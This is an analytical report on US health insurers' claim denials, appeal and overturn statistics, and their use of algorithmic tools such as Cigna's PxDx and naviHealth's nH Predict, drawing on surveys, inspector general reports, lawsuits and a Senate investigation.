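These effects are small for any one doctor, but they suggest that a state could save money by denying fewer claims. Dunn and colleagues estimate that Medicaid could cut fees by 10 percent and denials by 20 percent, keep the same number of doctors and save $10 per visit. They did not measure the benefits of denials, such as deterring fraud or steering patients to cheaper care, which would have to be worth at least $10 per visit to justify the current level of denials. Patients who can't find a doctor have no claims to deny, so counts of denied claims leave them out.

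### What denied patients report

None of these studies asked people why they gave up. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026 by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, comes closer. It analyzes 4,589 adults under 65 with private insurance, out of 6,353 adults under 65 whom the survey firm SSRS interviewed in the second half of 2025. About one in five said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. Only about half of those people appealed.

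Among respondents whose insurer refused prior authorization, 41 percent said the denial delayed care and 28 percent said a health problem got worse. Among those whose insurer refused to pay after treatment, nearly 70 percent said it cost their household more money and 43 percent were still paying off the resulting debt. These figures include people who appealed, so they don't isolate the harm from giving up. Response rates were low, between 1.5 and 14.4 percent depending on how SSRS reached people, and people too sick to contest a denial may well have been too sick to answer a survey.

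The foundation asked similar questions in 2023, and Gupta (2024) breaks down the answers in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*. That year, 45 percent of people who got a medical bill they thought insurance should have covered tried to challenge it, and 43 percent of those refused coverage for care said they or their doctor appealed. The table shows why the others did not. Its 2025 figures for prior authorization come from AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026), and those for claims come from Fierce Healthcare's article on the survey. People could give more than one reason, and a dash means that there is no published figure.

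| Reason for not contesting | Unexpected bill, 2023 | Refused care, 2023 | Prior authorization denial, 2025 | Claim denial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the right to do so | 54% | 45% | 34% | 56% |
| Unsure whom to contact | 25% | 40% | 32% | 34% |
| Doubted it would help | – | – | 43% | 55% |
| Had no time | 25% | 23% | – | – |
| Amount too small | 29% | – | – | – |

Fierce Healthcare reported the 55 percent figure as the share who thought an appeal *would* make a difference. This is probably an error, because the Commonwealth Fund lists the belief that an appeal wouldn't help among the main reasons people don't appeal.

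In 2023, 48 percent of people with incomes at least four times the federal poverty level challenged unexpected bills, as did 46 percent of those with incomes below twice that level. The two groups differed in their reasons for not challenging a bill. Among those who didn't, 58 percent of the poorer group were unsure of their rights, compared with 45 percent of the richer group. More than a third of the richer group said they lacked time, and more than a third said the amount was too small to bother with. Fewer than a quarter of the poorer group gave either reason. Sixty percent of people under 35 were unsure of their rights, compared with 45 percent of those over 50.

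Yaver's own survey of patients did find that someone earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal a denial than someone earning $100,000, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*. The link with education is less clear. In a study of 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019, described by InsuranceNewsNet, researchers found no link between education and contesting a claim, whereas the Social Security closings affected the least educated people most. One possible reason for the difference is that a doctor's office can resubmit an insurance claim without the patient doing anything.

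### Not knowing, not hoping and not coping

People who don't know they can appeal need to be told, which can be cheap. The information-only mailings in Pennsylvania cost about $20 for each additional person who enrolled. Leaving out the reminder postcard reduced their effect by about a fifth, which suggests that some people had not paid attention to the letter. Insurers already have to describe appeal rights in their denial notices, yet many patients are still unsure they have any. Another paragraph in the same notice probably won't help much, but a short separate letter or a reminder might.

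People who know they have a right to appeal but expect to lose need a better idea of the odds. In *Rationing by Inconvenience*, the journal article on Yaver's survey, patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to file one. That is a correlation, and some pessimism is reasonable. Among people in the 2025 survey who appealed a prior authorization denial, 30 percent got the care their doctor had recommended and a quarter got approval for something else, but a third got nothing. People who didn't appeal might have done better or worse if they had.

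People who are too ill or busy need someone to do the work for them. In Pennsylvania, about 30 percent of people called in response to the mailings, whether or not the mailings offered help with applying. Enrollment therefore probably rose from 11 to 18 percent because callers received help, not because they were promised it. The help raised the cost to about $60 per additional enrollee, which is still small compared with the average benefit of about $1,500 a year.

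Delay and fear add to the burden of appealing. Oscar, a man in his 30s in a Commonwealth Fund focus group, was busy and worried about his credit, so he paid for lab tests his insurer had refused to cover. Other participants said their doctors or hospitals had threatened to send overdue bills to collections while an appeal was pending. Help with the forms would not have been enough for them unless someone also put the bill on hold.

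Illness is the hardest of these reasons to measure, because the published survey results don't list it separately. Indirect evidence comes from Yaver's survey, where patients in worse health were less likely to win the appeals they filed, and from Pennsylvania, where the people who never called had more health problems than those who did. An offer of help that depends on a phone call may therefore miss many of the sickest people.

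## What appeal and overturn rates reveal about wrongful denials

When people give up on contesting a denial, official statistics record only a denial that nobody reviewed again. The statistics also include appeal and overturn rates. The appeal rate is the share of denials that patients or their doctors appeal, and the overturn rate is the share of those appeals that fully or partly reverse the denial. The table gives the main US figures. Marketplace plans are those people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

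| Population and period | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims for care already received, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Largest Medicare Advantage insurers, non-urgent prior authorization, 2025 | 12% | Not disclosed | 67% |
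| Largest Medicaid insurers, non-urgent prior authorization, 2025 | 14% | Not disclosed | 47% |
| Largest marketplace insurers, non-urgent prior authorization, 2025 | 18% | Not disclosed | 43% |
| New York, external review, 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | 38% |
| New York, external review, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Almost 53% |

In 2024, insurers selling plans on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied about 85 million in-network claims, according to KFF's analysis of their filings. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or roughly one in 320, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials that were appealed. But the low appeal rate exaggerates how many people gave up on money they were owed. Only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25 percent were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim. And when a hospital files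 a new claim instead of correcting a denied one, the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new claim.

Medicare Advantage insurers report on prior authorization requests, which are made before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. The appeal rate was 7.5 percent in 2019 and had risen by 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), gives figures on skilled nursing facilities, which provide post-acute care. It covers 19 insurers with 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

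The New York figures, from a study described by Healthcare Dive, cover only disputes that reach external review. MHANYS's *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* reports that reviewers overturned 46.7 percent of 51,394 denials over the whole period, from May 2019 to December 2025.

A federal rule required insurers to post their 2025 figures online by March 31, 2026. Medicare Advantage insurers had already been reporting most of this information to the government, but Medicaid and marketplace insurers had never faced a uniform federal requirement. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found large differences between companies. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90 percent of the denials that people appealed, and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 percent. Among marketplace insurers,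 Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16 percent. Insurers have to post percentages but not the number of appeals, so a rate of zero can mean either that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. The 67 percent for Medicare Advantage covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7 percent the year before.

*Variation in medical claim denials* defines "overturn rate" as the share of all initial denials that insurers later reversed, whether or not anyone filed a formal appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers at first denied 10.5 percent of claims for professional services, then reversed 60.8 percent of those denials, presumably often because a billing office had corrected and resubmitted the claim. The 60.8 percent can't be compared with the 80.7 percent in the table, which is a share of appeals.

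### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The denials that people appeal differ from those they accept, so an 80 percent overturn rate does not mean that 80 percent of all denials are wrong. The actual share could be much higher or lower.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 300 are wrong. Patients appeal 20 percent of the wrong denials and 2 percent of the right ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Of the 74 appeals, 60 succeed, so the insurer's appeal rate is 7.4 percent and its overturn rate is 81 percent. Suppose a second insurer also issues 1,000 denials, but 810 are wrong and patients appeal right and wrong denials equally often. Its published rates could be the same as the first insurer's, although it wrongly refuses nearly three times as many people.

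Doctors probably favor strong cases when choosing which denials to appeal, as they do when deciding which refused claims to resubmit. In a survey reported in AMA's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren’t there more?*, 62 percent of physicians said they had not appealed because past experience led them to expect to lose. But 48 percent said the patient's care could not wait, and 48 percent said they lacked the staff or resources. Those two reasons have little to do with whether the denial was right, and a patient who can't wait may have an especially strong case. The overturn rate therefore probably overstates the share of all denials that are wrong, but appeal statistics alone can't show by how much.

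The overturn rate also depends on who decides the appeal and what happens next. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer hears the first appeal, and if it upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the denial, that hurts the plan's star rating, the government's published score of its quality. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse a denial rather than let the appeal go further. If so, they may reverse some denials they could have defended. Medicaid and marketplace insurers face no automatic outside review, which may partly explain why they reverse fewer denials. Their lower overturn rates therefore don't establish that their first decisions are better.

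A denial can still be wrong after the insurer upholds it. External reviewers usually see cases in which the insurer has already rejected an appeal, and they still overturn nearly half. Besides the New York study, Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes one that found a 46 percent overturn rate across 51,236 cases in four states, including New York, from 2019 to 2023. These cases were selected twice, first when the patient appealed to the insurer and again when the patient persisted after losing.

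The rise in New York's overturn rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of appeals also rose, which should have lowered the overturn rate if the additional appeals were weaker. Insurers may have made worse decisions, more patients with good cases may have learned to appeal, or reviewers may have become more generous. The researchers didn't have data on every denial in the state, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

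### What 120 denials can and cannot establish

The nursing-facility figures show that a very high overturn rate can reveal little about how many denials were wrong. Of every 1,000 requests for admission, insurers denied 120. Patients or their providers appealed about 22 of those denials, and insurers reversed about 21. Nobody appealed the other 98. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 17 percent, if all 98 were right, to about 99 percent, if all 98 were wrong.

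The same calculation works for any set of appeal statistics, if the appeals reach the right result. The lowest possible share of wrongful denials is the appeal rate times the overturn rate, and the highest is 100 percent minus the share of all denials that insurers upheld on appeal. The table applies this calculation to two other kinds of post-acute care, using KFF's denial and appeal rates and the overturn rates in a second inspector general report from June 2026, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

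| For every 1,000 requests, June 2024 | Denials | Appeals | Reversals | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 120 | 22 | 21 | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 540 | 167 | 72 | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 650 | 234 | 84 | 13–77% |

Nursing-facility denials had by far the highest overturn rate, at 95 percent, compared with 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. But insurers reversed four times as many long-term care hospital denials per request, because they denied a much larger share of those requests. A regulator who ranked services by overturn rate alone would look first at the service with the fewest reversals per request.

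Some analysts assume that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. Rigney's *Opening the Black Box of Prior Authorization* added up UnitedHealthcare's 2025 Medicare Advantage filings and found about 1.11 million denials and 109,600 appeals, of which 57.7 percent succeeded, for a total of 63,314 reversals. Rigney applies the same rate to the remaining denials and projects roughly 653,000 wrongful denials in total. Rigney labels this figure a projection, but it depends on there being no selection effect in which denials are appealed. Without that assumption, the filings are consistent with any total from about 63,000 to about 1.06 million.

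Rigney's comparison of UnitedHealthcare's published numbers is more reliable. The company reported on its public page that it had approved 95.4 percent of Medicare Advantage requests, implying a 4.6 percent denial rate, but reported an initial denial rate of 12.9 percent in its filings. According to Rigney, the public approval figure includes requests approved after an appeal and requests from other lines of business. A company can therefore advertise a low denial rate partly because patients successfully appealed its denials.

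### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to narrow the range is to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) reports such a review. Investigators drew 250 prior authorization denials from those that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and kept the 247 that were eligible. Coding experts compared each case with Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records where medical need was in question. The denial normally stood if the first doctor thought the care unnecessary, whereas a panel of three had to confirm any opinion that it was necessary. This caution about finding insurers at fault may have made the estimate somewhat low.

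The investigators estimated that 13.3 percent of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent). In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80 percent of the denials that people appealed. Treating that overturn rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated the error rate about sixfold. People appealed 7.5 percent of denials, so the appeal statistics alone were consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 6 to about 99 percent.

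The sample also gives a rare measure of how many wrongful denials remain in place. Only 2.8 percent of all the denials were both wrong under Medicare's rules and reversed within three months, so roughly four in five of the wrongful denials still stood when the investigators asked for the files. Yet whenever someone had appealed a wrongful denial in the sample, the insurer had reversed it. These cases were few, but they suggest that most of the remaining wrongful denials stood because nobody appealed, not because an appeal failed.

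The 13 percent can't be applied directly to nursing facilities in 2024, where reversals on appeal alone amount to 17 percent of denials. The 2019 sample covered many services, with too few cases to estimate a rate for any one of them, and scans were the most common service among the wrongful denials. Many of the errors arose because insurers applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI. Since 2024, a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using criteria stricter than traditional Medicare's. The rule may have reduced such denials, or it may have made more of them clearly improper. Marketplace and Medicaid plans have different rules, so the 2019 estimate is even less applicable to them.

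Investigators could settle the nursing-facility question fairly cheaply by re-examining a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If they reviewed 250 and found that 40 percent of the requests were valid, adding the known reversals would bring the total share of wrongful denials to about 50 percent. The margin of error would be about 5 points, which would narrow the range of possible values from 82 points to about 10.

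### The insurers' reply

AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, objected to the June 2026 reports. According to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, AHIP said that insurers also deny requests for administrative reasons, such as missing documents or an out-of-network provider, and that they often reverse a denial because the provider's office later supplied missing information. KFF also accepts that missing documents may explain high overturn rates.

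This objection is serious because a denial can be wrong in two senses. The patient may have been entitled to the care, or the insurer may have misjudged the file it had. If a hospital sends the therapist's notes only on appeal, the patient was entitled to the care all along, but the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable.

HHS OIG's numbers partly support AHIP. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 of about 1.5 million prior authorization denials after appeals, or nearly 6 percent. Reversed denials of valid requests made up only 2.8 percent of the 2019 sample. Insurers may therefore have approved some requests on appeal that the inspector general's reviewers would not have. The evidence is weak, though, because the confidence interval for the 2.8 percent figure runs from 1.4 to 5.7 percent and the two figures come from different years.

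The same sample also included denials in which the documents were not missing. One insurer refused a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence, claiming it lacked records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the original request had included them. In other cases, insurers asked for unnecessary test results and denied the request when the doctor didn't send them.

Missing documents also don't readily explain why insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed nursing-facility denials but only 43 percent of those for inpatient rehabilitation, since both kinds of request usually come from hospitals. For rehabilitation, the overturn rate ranged from 14 to 86 percent across insurers. AHIP's explanation would have to account for these differences. Hospitals may prepare some requests less carefully, or some insurers may ask for more paperwork.

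AHIP also pointed to earlier evidence of waste, including an inspector general's estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was unnecessary or unreasonable. That is a good reason to review requests, but it doesn't show that insurers are denying the right ones. Even a denial that the insurer soon reverses can delay care. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many patients owe a daily charge while they wait in the hospital.

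### The "90 percent error rate"

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth, filed on behalf of the estates of two former members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, contains the best-known number in this debate. Its opening paragraph alleges that the company knows the nH Predict tool "has a 90% error rate." The tool, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need.

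The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) gives the basis for this 37 paragraphs later, where the plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that insurers' internal appeals or federal administrative law judges reverse over 90 percent of patient claim denials. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but do not know first-hand. The paragraph gives no count of appeals and no source. The complaint adds that over 80 percent of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal, but that is about the usual rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole, so it doesn't show that nH Predict is unusual.

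The 90 percent figure is an alleged overturn rate. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported it alongside the phrase "90% error rate", and The Hospitalist described reversals as the evidence for the tool's error rate. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The 0.2 percent also comes from the wrong population, because the complaint takes it from a KFF study of marketplace plans in 2021.

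Even if we knew what share of denials were wrong, that share would not be the tool's error rate, because it leaves out every patient whose care the company approved. In June 2024, naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests for nursing-facility admission. If nine in ten of those denials were wrong, wrongful denials would make up about 13 percent of its decisions on these admissions. It would also be unclear whether the tool, an employee or a missing document caused each wrongful denial. A naviHealth spokesperson said the company did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

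Official data have since given the plaintiffs firmer evidence on a narrower point. When patients appealed, insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's nursing-facility denials, according to HHS OIG, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. NaviHealth also denied a larger share of these requests than insurers that handled them internally (11 percent) or other contractors (9 percent). These figures concern admissions, whereas the original lawsuit was mainly about ending payment for patients already in a facility, and they don't show which decisions involved nH Predict. Still, when insurers reverse almost every denial that patients appeal, something is probably wrong with the initial decisions, whether in the insurer's judgment or in how it collects documents.

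Lokken's own case would have lowered the overturn rate. He was 91 and recovering from a broken leg and ankle when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility in July 2022. According to the complaint, he and his family appealed immediately, and the company rejected the appeal within two weeks. A case like his counts as a correct denial in the appeal statistics, although his estate maintains that he still needed the care.

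## How health insurers use algorithms to deny claims and predict appeals

Appeal statistics show how often an insurer reverses its decisions, but not how it made them in the first place. Outsiders have learned about that mainly from leaked records, former employees, lawsuits and one long congressional investigation. Most of this evidence concerns Cigna, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna.

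Other insurers use similar software. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, 84 percent of large health insurers in 16 states said they used AI for some purpose. According to Mello and colleagues, 37 percent used it for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims, and fewer than a quarter told doctors when they had used it. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that, among companies selling individual coverage that were using or exploring AI, 68 percent named approving prior authorization requests as a purpose and 12 percent named denying them. Insurers were reporting to their own regulators, so the 12 percent may be too low, and all these figures have probably risen since 2024.

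### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna will pay for with each diagnosis. The software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on each claim against this list and makes no predictions. If the pair is on the list, the software approves payment. If not, it marks the claim for denial as medically unnecessary and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, reported that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

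Internal records show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the development of Cigna's PxDx system, told ProPublica that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them. PxDx removed most of that cost.

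In 2014, Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage, for which it had until then paid every claim. In a presentation, the company estimated that PxDx would deny 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It also warned of "a negative customer experience," but added the test. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded and cost $300 to handle, the company would save about $113 per denial. If it had to spend $300 reviewing each claim before denying it, it would lose money on each denial.

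Those numbers make bulk denial profitable, but the denials may still have been correct. Muney said the listed claims were ones Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for care that could harm the patient. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, described the incentive bluntly: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Howrigon had no part in developing PxDx, so his remark is weak evidence of what its designers intended.

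A list of codes can still produce plainly bad decisions. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna used PxDx to deny the claim, then rejected his appeal because his records did not show a previous deficiency. By that reasoning, Cigna would not pay for the test that first diagnoses a deficiency. An external reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

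Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it never denies care, since it reviews claims only after treatment. The company called ProPublica's account of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to explain why. It later said that it passes any savings on to its clients, according to a follow-up ProPublica article. If so, much of the gain goes to the employers whose health plans Cigna runs, but Cigna has not published the amounts.

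The follow-up article also describes a May 2023 letter from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. She said that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80 percent of those appeals. If PxDx denials were similar, she wrote, people were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. That may well have happened, but her figures are for a different process, and, like any overturn rate, the 80 percent covers only denials that people chose to appeal.

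### nH Predict

Unlike PxDx, which gives a yes or no, nH Predict estimates how many days of post-acute care a patient will need. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this care for several insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry.

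The most detailed public evidence on the tool comes from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The subcommittee's majority staff wrote it after obtaining more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. One document projects a 16.6-day stay, based on "similar patients," for a patient who entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day.

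A forecast can shape the outcome long before a doctor signs anything, although insurers say that a doctor makes any final denial. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, or about four hours for a projection of 16.6 days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline.

A forecast can also be accurate on average but still be a poor guide to when someone's coverage should end. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 10 days of care and half need 24. A tool that predicts 17 days for everyone is correct on average, but if the insurer stops paying on day 17, it cuts off half the group a week too early. Past stays may also have been short because an earlier insurer stopped paying, in which case the old cutoff would look like a recovery in the database.

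nH Predict's role in admissions is less clear. According to notes in a naviHealth presentation from January 2022, a care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions and that the notes were wrong if they suggested otherwise. The subcommittee could not establish who wrote the notes or for whom.

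In April 2022, naviHealth also told the staff who took admission requests by phone not to guide doctors' offices through the questions or give them answers. The instruction may have been meant to keep staff from coaching callers to say whatever would get a patient admitted. It could also have left more requests incomplete, and the insurers cite missing information as one of the main reasons for their high overturn rates.

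A patient who successfully contests the end of coverage may soon have to do it again. In a July 2026 letter, the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients had received another termination notice after winning an appeal, and how soon. Each new notice puts the burden of appealing on the patient again, so someone who wins once may still give up the second time.

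### Automated review at UnitedHealthcare and CVS

UnitedHealthcare considered two other tools in early 2021. The first, the HCE Auto Authorization Model, sorted requests for procedures into those to approve automatically and those to send to staff. Its criteria included how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and the money that automatic approval would save. The second, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed reviewers to relevant evidence in the patient's file and cut six to ten minutes from each review. Minutes of a company committee describe this tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case."

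Neither tool could issue a final denial, but the denial rate rose when UnitedHealthcare tested the Auto Authorization Model. The reason recorded in the minutes was "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review," meaning evidence against the request. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

The company's explanation may be right, since hurried reviewers can miss good reasons to deny a claim. They can also miss good reasons to approve one, but the published minutes don't mention the model finding any. A tool that catches only missed reasons to deny will raise the denial rate, even if all its findings are accurate.

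An insurer might automate approvals cautiously because a denial can save it far more than an automatic approval. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving as many as 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs. It also estimated that 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. The savings average about $76 per automatic approval and $11,100 per denial, so a single approval that CVS would otherwise have denied could cancel the savings from about 145 automatic approvals. The $2.5 billion covers all of CVS's lines of business and includes correct denials, so it does not measure what the company gained from wrongful ones.

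CVS had already tested this trade-off in 2019. It trained a model on past requests to predict which ones its staff would approve, then tried it on newer requests at two settings. The results below are for Medicare Advantage.

| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | About $3.6 million saved |
| Maximize automatic approvals | 2.1% | More than $400,000 lost |

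A "mistake" was an automatic approval of a request that CVS staff thought the company should have denied. The published calculation assigned no cost to the opposite mistake, when the model leaves a valid request to a human who then denies it. At the savings setting, the mistake rate was 5.2 percent for post-acute care and 0.5 percent for acute hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2 percent of post-acute admissions. CVS did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

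CVS also bought software to shorten stays. In April 2021, a vice president told colleagues that she had to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for the following year. The largest proposed saving came from Post-Acute Analytics, a vendor's AI system that monitored patients in nursing facilities. CVS first expected the system to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but by November the company projected $77.3 million. CVS ended the program in 2023. The company evidently chose the tool to meet a savings target, and the documents do not show whether the stays it shortened had been too long.

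### Did automation raise denial rates?

The Senate subcommittee's best-known finding is that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled in two years while the company was introducing automation. The table compares this with figures for Humana and CVS. The CVS rates combine the subcommittee's figures for three types of facility.

| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
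|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, long-term acute care hospitals | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, all post-acute care | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |

UnitedHealthcare denied about 26,000 requests for facility care in 2020 and 75,000 in 2022. If it had kept its 2020 denial rate for each type of facility, it would have denied about 35,000 in 2022, so most of the increase came from higher denial rates rather than from more requests or a shift between types of facility. The increase barely showed in the company's denial rate for all kinds of care, which was 7.3 percent in 2019 and 7.6 percent in 2022.

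The timing does not establish that software caused the rise in the denial rate. UnitedHealthcare began moving post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021, which changed the managers, the procedures and the questions doctors' offices had to answer, as well as the software. Any of these changes could have contributed. The published minutes also don't show that the company used the Auto Authorization Model for nursing-facility requests. The denial rate for those facilities had already tripled between 2019 and 2020, before the committee considered either tool and before naviHealth took over.

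Humana's experience suggests that an insurer can raise its denial rate without new software. In late 2021, the company held two training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, each with more than 120 reviewers. The slides stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention", and in both sample cases the correct answer was to deny admission. The denial rate was 7 percent higher in 2022 than in 2019. It was 54 percent higher than in 2020, when Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. The subcommittee found no evidence that predictive software caused the increase.

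An insurer can refuse more care by reviewing more of it, even if its denial rate stays the same. CVS worked on several kinds of automation during the same years, but its denial rate hardly changed. The number of post-acute requests for which it required prior authorization rose by 57.5 percent, while enrollment grew by about 40 percent, so denials rose from about 36,000 to 61,000. In March 2022, the company set aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

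UnitedHealthcare's own test is better evidence that software can raise denials, because it compared decisions made with and without the model. But the committee minutes don't include the size of the increase, and the company has not published the cases. Researchers could test whether automation raised denials of nursing care by comparing offices that adopted the same tool at different times. They would then need to reread a sample of files to learn whether the additional denials were justified.

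### Predicting which denials people will appeal

On December 7, 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how naviHealth could use AI and machine learning. According to an email about the meeting, their goal was "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. They discussed collecting better medical information at the start and using appeal data to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" so that the company could act on them earlier.

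The group met again on January 9, 2023. According to a summary, the company had experienced "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. The meeting ended with a question for later: could machine learning compare past appeals with prior authorization data and flag similar cases? The purpose was to learn what was driving appeals and what the company could do during its review "to change the outcome of the appeal."

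A charitable reading is that the employees wanted to correct errors before patients had to appeal. Appeals are an obvious place to look for errors because someone has already checked those cases. The emails also discuss routine paperwork problems. About 15 percent of naviHealth's prior authorization requests still came through UnitedHealthcare's main online portal, which lacked naviHealth's checklist, so staff more often had to ask the doctor's office for missing information. If missing information caused many of the reversals, finding similar cases early would help patients.

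The Senate subcommittee suggests, less charitably, that UnitedHealthcare may have wanted to correct the denials it expected people to appeal, rather than wrongful denials in general. The phrase "change the outcome of the appeal" could mean approving a valid request so that no appeal is needed, or preparing a denial that will survive one. Humana had worked on its denial letters partly to help denials survive appeals. In 2019, a medical director there wrote that the criteria in one template were among "the biggest reasons we are able to uphold a denial on appeal." His changes also made the letters clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately, so a letter that helps the insurer on appeal is not necessarily unfair to the patient.

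A tool that predicts appeals could leave most wrongful denials in place, whether employees meant it to help patients or to protect the company's statistics. In the earlier example, patients appeal 60 of an insurer's 300 wrongful denials and 14 of its 700 correct ones. A perfect predictor flags those 74 cases, and careful reviewers approve the 60 valid requests. The other 240 people with valid requests are still denied, but the overturn rate falls from 81 percent to zero, so the insurer appears to have stopped making mistakes.

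An insurer could avoid this by also checking a sample of the denials that its tool does not flag. It could also train the tool to predict whether a denial is wrong instead of whether someone will appeal it, but it would then need to know the right answer in cases that nobody appealed. Neither step appears in the published emails. The emails record only early discussions, and the documents do not show that UnitedHealthcare built or used such a tool.

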